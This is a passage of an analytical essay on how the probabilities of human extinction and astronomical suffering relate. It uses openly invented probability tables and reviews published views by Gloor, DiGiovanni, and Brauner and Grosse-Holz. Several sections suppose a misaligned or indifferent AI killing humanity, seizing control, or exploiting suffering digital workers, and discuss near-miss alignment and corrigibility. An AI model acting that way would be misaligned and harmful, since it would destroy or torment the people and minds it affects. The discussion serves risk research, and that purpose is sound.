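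The swap also leaves the probability of extinction or suffering at 25.5 per cent, because the formula counts each extinction once, whatever follows it. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of extinction, the prospects of the survivors and the chance of at least one disaster, and still disagree about whether extinction makes suffering more likely or less.

They would disagree about how often an AI outlives humanity and how dangerous it would be. With the other numbers unchanged, extinction and suffering are independent if an AI survives in about 34 per cent of extinctions, because 34 per cent of 20 per cent is about 6.9 per cent. Someone who thinks a pandemic is the most likely cause of human extinction will probably put the share lower. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone and carry on without us, would put it much higher.

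### When extinction rules out suffering

Extinction rules out astronomical suffering only if it happens early enough and every powerful agent disappears too. A civilisation could torment minds for a million years before destroying itself.

Powerful agents can also disappear while humans survive. If 10 of the 70 points for "humans in charge" went instead to a permanent loss of advanced technology, the probability of astronomical suffering given survival would fall from 6.9 to about 6.3 per cent. The alternative to astronomical suffering caused by a powerful agent is therefore any future without such an agent, whether or not humans survive.

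How much this matters depends on how probable such futures are. MacAskill's estimate of less than 1 per cent, which relies partly on another species replacing us, would make them very unlikely. If the invented table had 1 per cent for "no powerful agent left" and 19 per cent for "AI alone", the probability of suffering given extinction would rise to 19 per cent, nearly as high as if AI always survived.

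### Shared causes

Even if extinction never led to suffering, the two could be positively correlated because the same things make both more likely. Reckless motorcyclists are more likely than other people to die young, and also more likely to spend decades disabled by a crash. A rider who dies at 20 can't be disabled at 50, but an insurer who learned that a group of riders had unusually many early deaths would also expect unusually many disabled survivors.

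An AI arms race is a plausible shared cause of extinction and suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite earlier arguments that racing makes it harder to keep AI aligned with its makers' goals, and that global turbulence could lead governments to break agreements and pass bad regulation in a hurry. The resulting misaligned AI might kill everyone, create workers that suffer, or do both. Sotala and Gloor do not estimate how strongly races affect either risk.

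War also makes both astronomical suffering and extinction more likely in general. Knutsson calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering, and gives the example of an escalating war between global powers with potent technology. Such a war could threaten human survival too. But if it killed everyone and destroyed every machine, it would prevent the suffering.

Baumann borrowed the idea of a risk factor from medicine, where smoking, for example, makes many diseases more likely. Knutsson's summary of the factors that Baumann and others have proposed includes advanced technology, large-scale space colonisation, a lack of effort to prevent suffering risks, conflict and malevolent actors. Advanced technology, conflict and malevolent actors plausibly increase the risk of extinction too. Space colonisation probably reduces that risk, because a disaster on one planet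 would no longer kill everyone, but it could increase the risk of suffering by providing room and energy for astronomical numbers of minds. A lack of effort to prevent suffering might have little effect on extinction.

Beliefs can be risk factors too. Knutsson draws on the philosopher John Leslie, who listed "risks from philosophy" that might contribute to human extinction. One was the idea of avenging justice, for example carrying out a threat of revenge. Knutsson thinks this idea also makes astronomical suffering more likely, which fits the case of an extortionist who carries out a threat. But he doubts that two others on Leslie's list, negative utilitarianism (the view that reducing suffering takes priority over everything else) and Arthur Schopenhauer's pessimism, are important risk factors for suffering. He suggests instead the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the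 universe, and the belief that adding more happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering. People who hold these beliefs would probably be unusually keen to prevent extinction.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes risk factors that mainly affect suffering from broader ones that also affect extinction or suffering in the near future. It adds that several risk factors together are probably much more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects.

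Because the risk factors compound, it matters whether they tend to occur together. As an invented example, suppose that a great war and a sadistic ruler each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and that astronomical suffering has a 50 per cent chance if both occur and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. If war and the ruler are independent, both occur in 1 per cent of futures, and the total chance of astronomical suffering is about 1.5 per cent. If they tend to occur together, so that both occur in 5 per cent of futures, the total is about 3.5 per cent, although neither has become more likely. Sadistic rulers might well start more wars, but Althaus and Baumann found only fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders make war more likely.

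### Shared uncertainty

Extinction and suffering can also be correlated in a person's estimates because both depend on a fact the person does not know. Suppose a coin may be biased, and nobody knows which way. The first toss does not affect the second, but if the first lands heads, it is reasonable to raise one's estimate that the second will too.

The difficulty of aligning AI is such a fact. People cannot prevent it, as they could an arms race, but they can learn more about it. Splitting the invented table into two equally likely cases shows what learning more would do. If alignment is hard, the probabilities of the first four outcomes are 5, 25, 20 and 50 per cent. If it is easy, they are 5, 5, 0 and 90 per cent. The averages are the numbers in the table.

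If the chances of suffering within each outcome are unchanged, extinction has a probability of 30 per cent and astronomical suffering 11.5 per cent when alignment is hard, compared with 10 and 5.5 per cent when it is easy. Someone who started with the averages of 20 and 8.5 per cent and then learned that alignment was hard should therefore raise both estimates, even though neither event would have caused the other.

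This works only because the table makes AI more dangerous than human rulers. If human rulers also had a 20 per cent chance of causing astronomical suffering, the total chance would be 19 per cent whether alignment was hard or easy, because a powerful agent persists in 95 per cent of futures either way. If human rulers were more dangerous than AI, learning that alignment was easy would lower the estimated risk of extinction but raise the estimated risk of astronomical suffering.

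DiGiovanni gives some reasons to think that alignment could increase suffering risks. An aligned AI could serve a tyrant or spread life that suffers, and a nearly aligned one could cause great suffering by getting human values slightly wrong (a "near miss"). He also thinks that alignment would reduce the suffering caused by indifferent AIs and by conflicts between them, and would give people more time to decide how to settle space. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing suffering risks, which is a weaker claim than that it increases them.

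Some unknown facts affect one risk much more than the other. If artificial minds cannot feel anything, most routes to astronomical suffering disappear, but an unconscious AI could still kill everyone. Someone who came to believe that machines cannot suffer should therefore greatly lower her estimate of S but barely change her estimate of E.

### Many routes to suffering

Most routes to astronomical suffering sound unlikely individually, but Althaus and Gloor argue in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay that this is less reassuring than it seems. They call the claim that powerful agents without compassion might cause vast suffering a "disjunctive prediction", meaning that it does not depend on any particular scenario. An indifferent AI with no use for workers that feel pain might still run simulations of evolution, and one useful action that happened to involve vast suffering would be enough.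 They find weak support for this claim in the history of life, where natural selection was equally indifferent and produced the misery of wild animals.

How much this raises the total depends on how the routes are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four routes has a 3 per cent chance of occurring. If they exclude one another, the chance that at least one occurs is 12 per cent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent. If they overlap completely, so that whenever one occurs they all do, it is 3 per cent.

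Complete overlap is an extreme case, but the routes do share conditions. Artificial workers, simulated minds and competition between the owners of digital minds would cause no suffering if artificial minds could not feel. Suppose there is an even chance that they can feel, and that if they can, each of the four routes independently has a 6 per cent chance of occurring. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 11 per cent, only slightly less than if the routes were independent.

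A shared condition matters much more if it is improbable. If it has a 5 per cent chance of holding, and each route has a 60 per cent chance once it does, then each route again has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 4.9 per cent. Identifying a hundred more routes that need the same condition could not raise that chance above 5 per cent.

This limits the disjunctive argument. Adding routes to astronomical suffering cannot raise its probability above the probability of the conditions all the routes require. For every route except natural suffering, those conditions include that a powerful agent persists.

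### How people judge "at least one"

Althaus and Gloor suspect that people underestimate suffering risks partly because they are bad at judging disjunctions. They cite *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993), in which participants read brief descriptions of cases and ranked seven categories to which each case might belong. Some categories contained others, as South America contains Brazil. Separate groups ranked the categories by how probable they were, how willing participants would be to bet on them, how inclined participants were to predict them, or how well they suited the description.

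Ranking Brazil above South America is a mistake when judging probability or placing a bet, since anything that belongs to Brazil also belongs to South America. It may be sensible when making a prediction, because "Brazil" is more informative, and no rule determines which category suits a description better. Yet participants ranked the smaller category above the larger one equally often in all four groups. Bar-Hillel and Neter take this to support the view that people judge probability by *representativeness*, or how closely a case resembles a category.

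Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* reports two further studies in which such errors were also very common. People seemed to have averaged the probabilities of A and B, and the paper reports that the errors did not come from reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". Someone who averaged the probabilities of the four routes above would put the chance of at least one at 3 per cent, when it would be 11.5 per cent if the routes were independent.

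People also make the opposite error. When they judge several exclusive possibilities separately, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole, and the excess seems to grow with the number of possibilities. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this with a model in which a person recalls a small sample of cases, estimates the probability from how many include the event, and then moves that estimate towards one half because the sample is small.

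With a sample of ten, and an adjustment equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a person would on average estimate the probability of an event at nearly 11 per cent when its true probability is 3 per cent. Estimates for four such events would add up to about 43 per cent. If the events are mutually exclusive, the true probability that one of them happens is 12 per cent, and the same person would on average estimate it at about 18 per cent if asked directly. The sample size and adjustment are illustrative, but anyone who lists scenarios of astronomical suffering, gives each a small probability and adds them up may overestimate the total in the same way.

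Althaus and Gloor's appeal to psychology is therefore a good reason to check an estimate of the whole against estimates of the parts, but it gives little reason to assume that the estimate of the whole is too low.

### Each route is a chain

A critic can reply that every route to astronomical suffering is a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe what may be the most basic law of probability, that a conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts. People often break this rule. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* recounts the best-known example, in which participants read a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which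 is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the lesson to futurists, whose predictions can seem more plausible with each added detail even though each detail makes them less probable. A story about a robot screaming in a mine on Mars is easier to picture than "an AI causes suffering somehow", but it is necessarily less likely.

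An AI could cause astronomical suffering by using workers that feel pain, but only if five conditions hold: the AI is powerful enough to run a vast workforce, it is indifferent to suffering, artificial workers can suffer, pain (or some design that happens to involve it) is more useful than the painless alternatives, and nobody can stop the AI before the suffering becomes astronomical. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 0.24 per cent, and the chance that at least one of four such independent routes happens is only about 1 per cent.

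The calculation can mislead in the other direction if the critic keeps dividing the story into steps, because any event, even one that has happened, looks improbable when described in enough detail. Some steps may also be nearly certain once the earlier ones hold. For example, an AI that had eliminated its rivals and did not care about suffering would face hardly anyone who could stop it. The important step is probably whether the AI would find some use for suffering minds. Althaus and Gloor's point has most force here, since suffering might be useful for many tasks and the AI would need only one that was large enough.

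The best account of the risk therefore has two parts. A few conditions must hold for nearly every route to astronomical suffering, and their probabilities multiply. If they hold, suffering could arise in many ways, each of which adds to the total probability. Whether that total is large depends mostly on the shared conditions, and listing more scenarios does not make those conditions more probable.

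Sotala and Gloor offer a more general reason to expect things to go wrong, which they call the Anna Karenina principle, after the novel's opening line about happy and unhappy families. In many undertakings, from domesticating an animal to keeping its gut bacteria stable, a lot of things have to go right and one mismatch can cause failure. If a good future is like this, bad futures will be more numerous than good ones. But a future can fail to be good without containing astronomical suffering, for example by being empty, dull, or populated by machines that feel nothing.

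Extinction could also come about in many ways. A pandemic, an asteroid or an AI could kill everyone, and an AI might do it to win a war, to collect energy or as a side effect of industry. So the disjunctive argument gives no particular reason to think that astronomical suffering is more probable than extinction, unless the ways it could come about are more numerous or more likely.

### Published estimates

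Sotala and Gloor claim that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. They support the probability claim by describing historical precedents and ways such suffering could arise, but give no number for either risk.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation advanced enough to colonise space would probably be able to make all its members' lives worth living, and that people have both selfish and unselfish reasons to want this. Sotala and Gloor reply that being able to prevent suffering does not guarantee preventing it. For example, around 2017 an estimated 795 million people were hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste. Advances in seafaring helped to make possible the Atlantic slave trade, in which ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

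These examples show that wealth and technology do not automatically prevent misery. They do not establish how likely astronomical suffering is, because nothing in human history has come near that scale, and the same centuries also brought the abolition of slavery and large falls in child mortality.

DiGiovanni is more cautious. He writes that the worst suffering risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction, but gives no figure. He mentions that one might expect them to be very improbable because there is no direct evidence for them and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But he argues that technological progress could make space settlement possible and give powerful agents the means to cause suffering on a vast scale, possibly as a by-product.

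The two positions may be compatible, since DiGiovanni is talking about the worst cases, while Sotala and Gloor include any future in which a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In the invented table, suffering has a total probability of 8.5 per cent and extinction 20 per cent, which are loosely comparable. If only one in a hundred of the suffering futures were of the worst kind, their probability would be less than 0.1 per cent, and DiGiovanni would also be right.

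Such improbable cases could still account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose that ordinary suffering futures have an 8 per cent chance and contain one unit of suffering each, and that the worst have a 0.1 per cent chance and contain 1,000 units. The ordinary ones then contribute 0.08 units in expectation and the worst contribute 1. DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst outcomes requires this kind of imbalance, and it also requires that those outcomes be likely enough for their expected suffering not to be negligible.

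In *How likely are s-risks*, a forum discussion, a user asked whether anyone had published even rough probabilities comparing astronomical suffering with extinction from misaligned AI. The user later summarised a reply as saying that suffering risks seemed much less likely than either extinction or successful alignment. That wording is consistent with both of the probabilities the user then asked about, roughly one in a thousand and one in a million.

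Forecasts of extinction do not give the probability of astronomical suffering. Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates from 2025 and 2026 are mainly about how many people would die, and a forecast that an AI will kill everyone leaves open what it would build afterwards. The forecasts can, however, help to interpret Sotala and Gloor's "comparable". A suffering risk comparable to Levin's 29 per cent for extinction or a tiny, captive remnant would be enormous. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, a comparable suffering risk would be hundreds of times smaller.

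Even a future with far more happiness than suffering could contain astronomical suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. They consider this far too confident, because much may happen that nobody has thought of. Even if the ratio were right, a future with 10^35 happy lives could include about 10^29 equally unhappy ones. That is ten thousand times as many as in their example of a suffering risk, and enough to count as one by the historical definition.

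## How preventing extinction changes the probability of astronomical suffering

Preventing human extinction gives humanity a future but doesn't determine which one. Althaus and Gloor, in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, compare this to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets lead to utopias by almost anyone's standards. The other good ones lead to vast happiness and possibly some serious suffering, and the bad ones lead to suffering on a scale that Earth has never seen.

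Althaus and Gloor think a future in which humanity survives is good on average if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They are less sure that the typical such future is good, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely outcomes. In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, one might be worth +1,000, 40 worth +1 and 59 worth −2. The average is about +9, even though 59 of the 100 futures are bad.

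In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) guessed that a future close to the best possible was about 40 times less likely than one in which space colonisation goes ahead and produces much less happiness. His own hunch was nearer 100 times, but he made some allowance for more optimistic people. He also thought that futures with vast suffering and hardly any happiness were very rare, since most would contain both. When a reader asked whether anyone had estimated the probabilities of the outcomes he described, he said he knew of no principled estimates.

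Althaus and Gloor advise people who care most about suffering to make the future less likely to go badly if humanity survives, rather than spend everything on making survival more likely. That advice treats the probability of survival and the quality of the future after it as separate matters. In practice the same project can affect both, but the effects are easier to follow starting with a project that only prevents extinction.

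### Extinction, suffering and a good future as competing events

In a simple model, humanity's future depends on which of three events happens first: extinction, the start of lasting astronomical suffering, or the start of a lasting good future. The first to happen rules out the other two. The model uses invented, constant rates of 0.10 per century for extinction, 0.02 for astronomical suffering and 0.08 for a good future. A rate of 0.10 per century means a chance of about 0.1 per cent each year until one of the events happens.

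The rates add up to 0.20, so in the year when one of these outcomes occurs, the chance that it is extinction is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50 per cent. The chance is 10 per cent for lasting suffering and 40 per cent for a good future. The calculation is the same for every year, so these are also the overall probabilities. Now suppose that people lower the extinction rate and affect nothing else.

| First event (all rates invented) | Extinction rate 0.10 | Extinction rate 0.05 | Extinction rate 0 |
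|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Lasting suffering | 10% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Lasting good future | 40% | 53.3% | 80% |

Halving the rate of extinction reduces its probability by less than half, because the future stays undecided for longer (667 years on average instead of 500) and extinction can occur throughout that time.

The good future remains four times as likely as the bad one, because their rates of 0.08 and 0.02 are unchanged. Daniel's observation about shelters also holds. If humanity avoids extinction, the chance of suffering is 20 per cent in every column. But when the extinction rate halves, the overall chances of suffering and of a good future both rise by a third.

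To avoid that rise, work against extinction would have to lower the rate of suffering as well. With the extinction rate at 0.05, the overall chance of suffering stays at 10 per cent if the suffering rate falls from 0.02 to about 0.0144, a cut of 28 per cent. A smaller cut leaves suffering more likely than before.

In this example nothing follows extinction. That is realistic if nobody is left who could cause suffering, but not if an AI survives.

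### Why the cause of extinction matters

Suppose that, in the invented table of five outcomes, people remove the 5 per cent chance of "no powerful agent left", perhaps by deflecting asteroids and stopping pandemics, and that this probability spreads over the other outcomes in proportion to their size. Every other figure then grows by a factor of 1/0.95, so the total probability of astronomical suffering rises from 8.5 to 8.9 per cent. Extinction falls from 20 to only 15.8 per cent, rather than 15, because AI causes extinction in some of the futures where people avoid these other disasters.

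Suppose instead that people move 5 percentage points of probability from "AI alone" to "humans in charge". The chance of astronomical suffering is 20 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, so those 5 points now contribute 0.25 points to the total probability of astronomical suffering instead of 1. The total falls from 8.5 to 7.75 per cent.

Moving 5 percentage points of probability from "AI alone" to "humans under AI" would also lower the probability of human extinction by 5 points, but it would leave the probability of astronomical suffering at 8.5 per cent, because both outcomes have a 20 per cent chance of such suffering.

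These results depend on the invented premise that human rulers are less dangerous than AI. If human rulers had a 30 per cent chance of causing astronomical suffering, moving 5 percentage points from "AI alone" to them would raise the total probability of such suffering by half a point. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible, though only very tentatively, that a misaligned AI spreading through space would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If he is right, preventing extinction by AI loses the advantage it has in the table.

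### Disasters that humanity might survive

Gloor considers preventing extinction from the standpoint of downside-focused views, which in practice give priority to making bad outcomes less likely. He thinks that humans would almost always need space colonisation to cause astronomical suffering, and that human extinction would make colonisation much less likely. He allows that computers using all the energy available on Earth could perhaps hold enough minds for suffering on that scale. Surviving humans might also relieve suffering elsewhere, but he doubts that there is much to relieve, because the observable universe appears empty. He concludes that people with downside-focused views have more to lose than to gain from space colonisation.

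Efforts to prevent extinction do not necessarily make astronomical suffering more likely. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone, and the survivors' descendants might rebuild and settle space anyway. Gloor puts the chance that such a disaster would only delay colonisation at roughly 80 to 93 per cent. The delay itself would hardly matter, and he cites Bostrom's 2003 calculation that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions.

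Gloor infers from his estimate that preventing all biological and nuclear disasters would make space colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. That is about right only if such a disaster would otherwise be certain to happen. If the chance of one were 10 per cent, and 7 to 20 per cent of such disasters permanently prevented colonisation, preventing them all would make colonisation only about 0.7 to 2 per cent more likely.

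Gloor admits that the estimate of recovery has a weak basis. He had not looked into it in much detail and mostly deferred to people who had, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. A reader objected that he seemed to treat population as the only obstacle to rebuilding. He replied that survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals, as well as metals already mined, and could grow slowly without cheap fossil fuels. He added that if total extinction is very unlikely, humanity would have several attempts at rebuilding.

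Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, quote Tomasik as saying that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a nontrivial chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of causing only mayhem and conflict. For that reason, he stopped supporting work to reduce extinction risks that do not involve AI.

How dangerous a second civilisation would be matters at least as much. Gloor thinks it would more likely than not be worse than ours, but he has little confidence in this. Without easily available fossil fuels, it would be poorer at each level of technology. Slower development might spread power more evenly, or give people more time to become civilised or more conformist.

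Writers disagree about whether a civilisation that recovered from collapse would have worse values than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Nick Beckstead's argument that its values would be worse on average, since the present period of social progress looks unusually promising compared with the rest of history. They add that nobody understands the causes of this progress well enough to be sure it would resume. They also cite Paul Christiano, who thinks a rebuilt civilisation would recover most of what Earth had to offer, because any society that keeps reflecting on morality should eventually reach good values. Neither view can be checked against a past case, because no global civilisation has yet collapsed and recovered.

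Preventing a disaster can make astronomical suffering less likely even if the civilisation that would emerge after a recovery is only slightly more dangerous than ours. Suppose that the disaster would leave an 85 per cent chance of recovery. Preventing it then replaces an 85 per cent chance of a second civilisation with the certainty of keeping the first. The chance of astronomical suffering is the same either way if the second civilisation is about 18 per cent more likely than ours to cause it (1 ÷ 0.85 is about 1.18), and prevention lowers the chance if the second is more dangerous than that. For Gloor's whole range of recovery chances, this threshold runs from about 8 to 25 per cent.

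Gloor tentatively concludes that the benefits of a more stable world do not outweigh the greater chance of colonising space. By his own figures, though, this conclusion would reverse if a second civilisation were only a quarter more dangerous than ours. Nobody can judge the morals of an imaginary society that precisely, so we don't know whether preventing nuclear war and pandemics raises or lowers the probability of astronomical suffering. The effect is also small if recovery is likely, unless the second civilisation would be very different from ours.

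This uncertainty does not justify letting disasters happen. Gloor says that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction and should look for ways to reduce suffering that others can support. DiGiovanni agrees, warning that disruptive attempts to raise the risk, especially violent ones, would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and could cause catastrophes that leave a damaged world behind.

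### Preventing extinction by AI

Nuclear war or a pandemic would set technology back, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would advance technology as far as it could and would probably colonise space for its own purposes. Gloor therefore thinks that failing to prevent this kind of extinction often also means failing to prevent suffering.

An AI with compassionate goals might still run simulations or use workers that could be sentient. But Gloor expects it to accept some loss of efficiency to avoid suffering, for instance by running fewer or cruder simulations or building robots that are happy most of the time. This is his main reason for thinking that successful alignment would prevent most of the suffering in a future that AI controls.

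Gloor sees the danger in partial success. He coined the term "aligned-ish AI" for the whole range of outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, from excellent to terrible, with near misses among the terrible ones. He expects most failures of this sort to cause no more suffering than an AI with random goals would, but thinks a few could be far worse. Humans care about creating sentient minds, whereas an AI with random goals does not. An AI that shared this interest but had too narrow an idea of suffering might create many minds whose pain it overlooked, such as insect-like digital creatures.

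The earlier table can show how many near misses would cancel the benefit. Suppose that alignment work moves 5 points away from "AI alone", with some going to near misses that are certain to cause astronomical suffering and the rest to "humans in charge". The total probability of astronomical suffering stays at 8.5 per cent if about 0.8 of the 5 points, or nearly one in six, go to near misses. If each near miss also contains 100 times as much suffering as an ordinary bad future, the expected amount of suffering stays the same when only about one in 670 of the points moved goes to near misses. Someone who cares about the probability of astronomical suffering could therefore welcome an alignment project that someone who cares about its amount would fear.

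Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if the people doing it give little thought to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. He recommends making an AI *corrigible*, meaning that people can find and correct its flaws after it starts running. He also favours training AI on what a human overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time, rather than on quick reactions.

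A third suggestion is to begin with a low-impact AI that makes the world more stable and prevents arms races without containing a full description of human values. This would give people more time to decide what to do next, and the AI would have no such description that a sign error could invert. Gloor is also enthusiastic about work on AI policy, since careful and cooperative development should be beneficial according to every moral view.

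Much of this caution is ordinary good engineering, so Gloor expected many researchers to adopt it whatever their ethics. He made an exception for cases where researchers believe they have little time. A method that is more likely to succeed but might fail horribly could then tempt people who mainly want a utopia, while those who mainly fear dystopia would reject it.

These are reasoned guesses from 2018. Alignment work has the strongest case of any way to prevent extinction, because it targets an agent that would otherwise survive and cause suffering. How much it helps depends on how often near misses happen, which nobody knows.

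### The case that preventing extinction does more good than harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz write for a broader audience than Gloor. They assume that the far future matters and that the welfare of all beings can be added together. They estimate the value of futures in which humans or their successors colonise space, because nearly all expected beings live in those futures.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by projecting today's world into space, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. Their model gives a good future if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a bad one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a million times fewer neurons than a human counts for a millionth as much under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second. Under the second rule, small wild animals, many of which die painfully soon after birth,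 outweigh people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the projection inconclusive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. Those agents might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things that are neutral to us, or want the exact opposite of what we want. The last seems very unlikely, and even an agent that only wanted to make paperclips would have no particular objection to happy people. They therefore expect future agents to devote far more resources to deliberately creating happiness than misery. They concede that suffering might come as a side effect, as it does in factory farming, but think the happiness of minds designed to be as happy as possible would probably outweigh it.

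This argument is about the balance of happiness and suffering, so it does not show that astronomical suffering is improbable. Its proponents accept that colonisation looks bad on relatively strong suffering-focused views.

In a critique of their article, DiGiovanni accepts that its conclusion is likely if happiness and suffering weigh roughly the same, but denies that it is robust. He argues that agents who share the values of most people alive today would also value existence and growth, and would spread life along with its misery. He also thinks wealth and intelligence do little to protect beings without power. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come.

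### Leaving the decision to later generations

A popular argument for survival is that it keeps options open. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, descendants who know more than we do could decide whether to colonise space at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of this choice option value. They think it is small, although they generally favour reducing extinction risk.

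Future people would decline to colonise space for moral reasons only if they had good values, an accurate picture of what colonisation would be like, and enough unselfishness to forgo its profits. They would also need enough coordination to stop every group from leaving. People with all these qualities would probably run a decent space civilisation anyway. The worst futures come from indifferent or malicious agents, and moral concerns won't stop them from colonising space.

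Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers for a person who is unsure whether reducing bad things is all that matters and whether good or indifferent agents will control the future.

| Moral view after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Only reducing bad things matters | −100 | −10 (0 if they can decline) |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | +100 |

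If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the choice and −1.25 with it, because the good agents avoid a loss of 10 in one case. The loss of 100 remains. In a separate model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and +0.9, option value was 0.07.

Gloor makes the same criticism. He says the main danger is that things will pass a point of no return before anybody has finished deliberating, not that careful, kind people will deliberate for centuries and then act on their conclusions. He still gives the argument some weight, since our descendants might discover something that changes the comparison, for example that suffering they could relieve matters more than suffering they might cause.

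### If others fill the universe instead

So far, this section has assumed that if no powerful agent is left, the only astronomical suffering would be natural suffering. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species could evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left, or aliens could settle the region that we would have settled. They expect our considered values to overlap more with those of other humans than with those of a new species or aliens, so they think being replaced by either would usually be worse than human survival.

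The argument matters most to people who are pessimistic about humanity. A pessimist prefers an empty universe to human colonisation, but extinction looks less attractive if somebody even less concerned about suffering would colonise space instead. An optimist might see extinction as worse than before if aliens are bad, or as less bad if they are merely not as good as us.

This argument weakens the table's earlier result but does not reverse it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that if humans die out, there is a 30 per cent chance that others will colonise space. If these others have a 20 per cent chance of causing astronomical suffering, the same as the table's AI, then the outcome "no powerful agent left" carries a 6 per cent chance of suffering instead of zero, and the total starts at 8.8 per cent. Removing that outcome still raises the total to 8.9 per cent, so the increase shrinks from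 almost half a point to about 0.15 points.

Preventing extinction would lower the chance of astronomical suffering only if the successors who might otherwise colonise space were more than 3.3 times as dangerous as the mixture of outcomes that would follow our survival. This figure assumes a 30 per cent chance that such successors appear. DiGiovanni's general rule is that if *p* is the probability that others colonise space after our extinction, they must be more than 1/*p* times as bad as we would be. He notes that even this threshold is a little too low, because successors from Earth would need millions of years to evolve and aliens might need billions to arrive, and by then the expansion of the universe would have put more galaxies out of reach.

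There is almost no evidence about whether such successors would be three times worse. DiGiovanni mentions that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals. They have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown a capacity for planned aggression that is unusual among primates. Humans are the only technological species we have observed, so we can't say whether we are kinder or crueller than most.

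A reader of the critique argued that alien civilisations that value spreading life at any cost will tend to take more space than those that consider how that life feels, so the first kind may hold most of the settled universe. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but suggested that evolution might not produce such single-minded creatures, and that meeting them could make things worse because humans who spread into space might end up fighting them. The reader added that compassionate humans might invite extortion. The possibility that others would replace humans is therefore a reason to favour survival, though probably too weak to decide the matter alone.

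### Suffering that survivors could relieve

The universe might already contain suffering that nobody has noticed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that after long reflection we might come to care about things we now overlook, perhaps even the basic processes of physics, and that our descendants could then improve them. They tested the idea with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation whose inputs they described as wild guesses.

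Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about. They assume that, if it is, a quarter of all altruistic resources would go to relieving what is bad, and that future agents spend 40 times as much on helping as on harming. Of the resources spent on either, harm then takes 2.5 per cent and relief takes 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.975, or about 5 per cent. On these figures, survivors relieve twice as much suffering as they deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because there might not be enough suffering out there to use all the resources set aside for relieving it.

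DiGiovanni accepts every input except the ratio of 40 to 1, which he would lower to at most 10 to 1. He argues that agents who spread successfully will tend to favour existence, and might try to help an alien population by enlarging it. At 10 to 1, harm takes about 10 per cent and relief 4.5 per cent, which reverses the result. The two are equal at about 20 to 1. No one can measure how much beings in the distant future will spend on kindness, so the estimate does not reliably support either side.

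Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, warns people who want to minimise suffering against welcoming extinction, because only humans or their superintelligent successors could phase out the suffering of wild animals on Earth. DiGiovanni thinks people are unlikely to do this by default, because environmentalists would resist it and even many vegans object to interfering with nature.

DiGiovanni also supposes a one-in-a-million chance that survivors spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate an equivalent amount. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wildlife, which would cancel the benefit even if survivors ended all wild-animal suffering on Earth. The conclusion of this simple calculation depends on the probability, which he chose to be conservative. A probability ten times smaller would leave room for a benefit.

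### Global stability

Real projects seldom change only the chance of extinction. In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor say that work on global stability plausibly improves both humanity's chance of survival and its prospects if it survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue that treaties, disease surveillance and habits of cooperation could reduce war and arms races, and that a more peaceful world would probably develop AI more carefully. Their Fermi estimate is that preventing disasters short of extinction has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction itself.

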